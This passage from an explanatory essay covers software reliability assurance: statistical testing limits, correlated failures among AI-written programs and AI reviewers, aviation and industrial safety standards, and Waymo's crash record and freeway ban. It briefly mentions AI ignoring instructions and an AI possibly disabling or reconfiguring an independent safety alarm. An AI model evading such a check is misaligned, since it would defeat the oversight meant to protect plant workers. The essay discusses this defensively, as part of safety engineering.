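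Civil aviation often aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That target isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). But to demonstrate it by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

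In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for ways to shorten the test. One is a *reliability growth model*, which predicts a program's future failure rate from how quickly the rate has fallen as programmers fixed bugs. For one experimental program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. Waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take about 340,000 years.

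Running tests faster than real time helps more, but only for systems that seldom receive an input. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could reach the same target in 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system may handle ten inputs a second, so it would not benefit.

The gas alarm is closer to the second case, because it has to act only when gas leaks. If the plant will accept one failure in 1,000 leaks, the engineers need 3,000 simulated leaks without a failure. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

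### Trials that resemble use

Those 3,000 leaks have to vary the way real leaks do. Suppose the tester restarts the alarm each time and releases the gas before the first reading. The siren sounds on time in all 3,000 tests, and the rule of three gives a failure rate of at most 0.1%. But a real leak can begin at any point in the cache's 60-second cycle, and the siren is on time only if the next measurement comes within 10 seconds. The alarm would be late for 50/60, or 83%, of real leaks. The 0.1% limit applies only to leaks that start just after a restart, so it can't be used to estimate how often the alarm would fail in the plant.

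Engineers call the mix of inputs that a system receives in real use its *operational profile*. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it to another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). A benchmark score reflects the benchmark's mix of tasks, so they reweight results to match what users ask for. Their method assumes that the model starts every task afresh, so it doesn't cover agents, whose earlier actions affect what happens later.

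A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except a long period of use without failures. The same problem arises when a developer replaces the model in an AI that operates a system, because the record of past use belongs to the old model. AI companies now release new models every few months.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate how far a good track record can make up for a short test, for someone who starts with no other information. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours but only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000.

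They treat a development method similarly. If all *n* products of a method have met their reliability targets, the next one has a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of meeting its own. If a team's AI has built 20 successful components, the next has a 21/22 chance of success, or about 95%. AI could build 1,000 components and raise that chance above 99.9%, but only if someone had established that each one met its target, which is the original problem.

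### Why a second model may miss the same fault

One safeguard is to have a different AI model check the work. If each model misses one fault in 100 and their failures are independent, only one fault in 10,000 should get past both. Engineers had hoped that people's failures would also be independent.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, which described part of a missile defence system. The researchers ran the resulting 27 programs on a million random inputs, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight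 programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were simple gaps in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Of the programs the agents wrote, 48 passed a first screening. Two or more of these failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 contains them all.

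Having three programs vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, because voting removed isolated mistakes. But it didn't remove shared ones, so 32% of the three-program groups failed, nearly all of them on about 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and also found that their solutions did not fail independently. Combining five solutions by vote raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The gain was even smaller when all the solutions came from one model.

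Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them, so this overlap may grow as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

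Choosing dissimilar models reduces the overlap in their errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by how poorly their texts compressed together. The most dissimilar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, but they still agreed more often than chance would produce.

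These are all compact tasks, and most of the studies measured agreement or voting instead of code review. The effect on review could still be large. Suppose a coding agent introduces a fault in 2% of its changes and a reviewing model misses 10% of those faults. Then 0.2% of changes contain an undetected fault. If half the faults come from misunderstandings the reviewer shares, and it misses all of those and 10% of the rest, the figure rises to 1.1%. More reviewers with the same misunderstandings cannot bring it below 1%.

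A second check is better if it works differently from the first. Suppose the gas alarm has an elaborate main program, which tests show fails on at most one leak in 10,000, and a very simple backup with a proof of correctness. The engineers think there is at most a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault. If the two uncertainties are unrelated, the chance that both fail on a given leak is at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. Establishing the main program's failure rate takes only 30,000 failure-free trials. But if the main program, its tests and the backup's specification all rely on the same wrong belief about the age of readings, the uncertainties are related and the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

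### What aviation and industry accept

Since testing can't demonstrate the highest levels of reliability, safety standards mostly require evidence about how engineers developed and checked the software. In aviation, the main standard is DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept. It sets stricter objectives when a software failure would be more serious. At the top level, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, engineers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and people other than the developers must do many of the checks. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself.

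DO-178C doesn't accept a predicted failure rate in place of this work. It gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data. Its stated reason, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, is that these methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

The standard has a rule that would have helped with the gas alarm. Programmers often add a requirement that doesn't come from any higher-level one, such as keeping each reading for 60 seconds. DO-178C calls this a *derived requirement* and obliges the team to send it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. The assessors would have had both numbers, the 60 and the 10. The rule works only if the programmer records the choice, and an AI that writes code could be told to record every such choice.

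A supplement, DO-333, lets proofs replace some reviews and tests. The applicant must show that the method never accepts a false claim, and must state and justify every assumption in the formal model. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, which is reasonable because faults in verified systems have often turned up in parts the proof didn't cover.

Under a related rule, a tool needs approval if it replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output. An AI that writes code doesn't need approval if engineers carry out all the usual checks on the code, and an AI that writes proofs doesn't need it if an approved proof checker examines them. An AI reviewer that replaced a human reviewer would need approval, and nobody has an established way to show that a large language model qualifies.

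IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial control, divides safety functions into four levels. For a system in continuous use, the top level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years. Software with 3,000 installations could accumulate those hours in 11 years. The standard can accept a good operating history as evidence, but only if the past inputs match the planned use and every failure was recorded.

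The standard otherwise recommends techniques for each level. It highly recommends formal methods at the top level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also highly recommends statistical testing there, although such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest level.

Aviation regulators in Europe and the US are moving cautiously on AI that operates aircraft systems, and neither approach makes it easy to get a general-purpose language model approved to control an aircraft. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later. It proposed its first detailed standards for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that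 stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps changing in use, and favours starting with low-risk applications.

### Waymo's record on streets and freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis have an unusually large field record for an AI system whose failures can kill people. The system drives cars and doesn't prove theorems, so its record can't show whether skill at one carries over to the other, but it does show how much field data can establish.

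*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 271 million driverless miles with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo calls this an 82% reduction, according to *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026). Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. With that many crashes, random variation leaves the reduction between about 79% and 85%. The comparison with human drivers is a larger source of doubt because it depends on how Waymo matched roads and conditions.

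An independent study found a similar advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, so the average doesn't hold everywhere.

The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had never been in a fatal crash, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the national average.

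In November 2026, California barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that another seemed to try to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including those outside California.

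The ban is consistent with the 82%. Fortune reported that, according to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in the injury figures. An average can also hide poor performance in rare situations. If one trip in 5,000 meets a closed lane and the car gets half of those wrong, 99.99% of all trips still go well, but road workers in the closed lanes face a car that fails half the time.

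The fault's history is more worrying than the fault itself. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the DMV says the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second halt to freeway rides in 2026. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair needs its own evidence. Millions of ordinary miles after the May repair would have provided little evidence about how the cars handled closures, because so few of those miles included one.

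Waymo has to show that its corrective action works before the DMV will lift the restriction. A convincing test would put the cars through hundreds of varied closures, including ones that Waymo's engineers didn't design. If the cars handled 300 closures without a failure, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 1% per closure, provided the test closures resembled those on real freeways.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

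A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting with an explicit claim, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For the gas alarm, the claim might be that, on this plant's hardware, the siren sounds within 10 seconds of the gas passing 50 ppm if the sensor reacts within 4 seconds.

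| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | The program has a stated property for every input | Whether the property is the right one and the assumptions hold |
| Benchmark | The AI can usually do tasks like those in the test | Whether this particular program is correct |
| Field data | How often the system fails in actual use | Very rare failures, new conditions and updated versions |
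| Human review | The requirements and assumptions suit this plant | Faults that reviewers miss or misunderstand in the same way as the AI |

Each part of the alarm's claim needs its own evidence. A proof can show that the siren is on time if the cache keeps readings for no more than 6 seconds. Engineers have to measure the sensor's delay and repeat the measurement as the sensor ages. The plant's managers have to accept the extra wear. Tests on the installed alarm, with gas released at random times, can expose a mistake in any of these steps. An AI could write the code, the proof and most of the tests, but its benchmark scores would hardly matter as evidence for the claim. The scores help mainly in choosing which AI to try, though mathematics scores do little to distinguish the leading models.

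Proofs can support more of this argument than they once could. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problems. After the proofs about compression libraries and xv6, that view is too pessimistic for properties such as never crashing. Their other objection, that the formal description may not match the real system, still applies.

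Someone who believes that skill carries over could let AI build critical components today, with a proof checker and the usual tests confirming the result. They would also expect people to hand over more of the specification to AI within a few model generations. Even on this view, each product needs its own evidence, however capable the AI is, just as a very capable engineer's code goes through the same checks as anyone else's.

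Those who consider mathematics a misleading guide to AI's performance on large systems would use AI to find bugs, suggest tests and draft code that people then review in full. The chip results showed that Kruer's exception for firms that already pay for rigorous specification and validation is too broad for safety-critical work.

If AI's success on large systems depends on written specifications, it can implement any component whose requirements and assumptions people have collected and checked against the real equipment, and prove that component correct. It can also search for missing requirements, but it shouldn't approve the ones it finds. This division of work fits existing standards best, since DO-178C already separates writing code from approving the requirements behind it.

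None of the three views supports giving a current language model sole control of something that could kill people. Its operators wouldn't know its failure rate, and the incidents involving ignored instructions show that a clear rule isn't always enough. A plant could still let an AI run the ventilation if a small alarm with its own sensor could shut off the gas whatever the AI did. The safety case would then rest mainly on the alarm, which is simple enough to prove correct and test thoroughly. The engineers would also have to show that the AI can't disable the alarm, change its settings or cause a leak too fast for it to stop.
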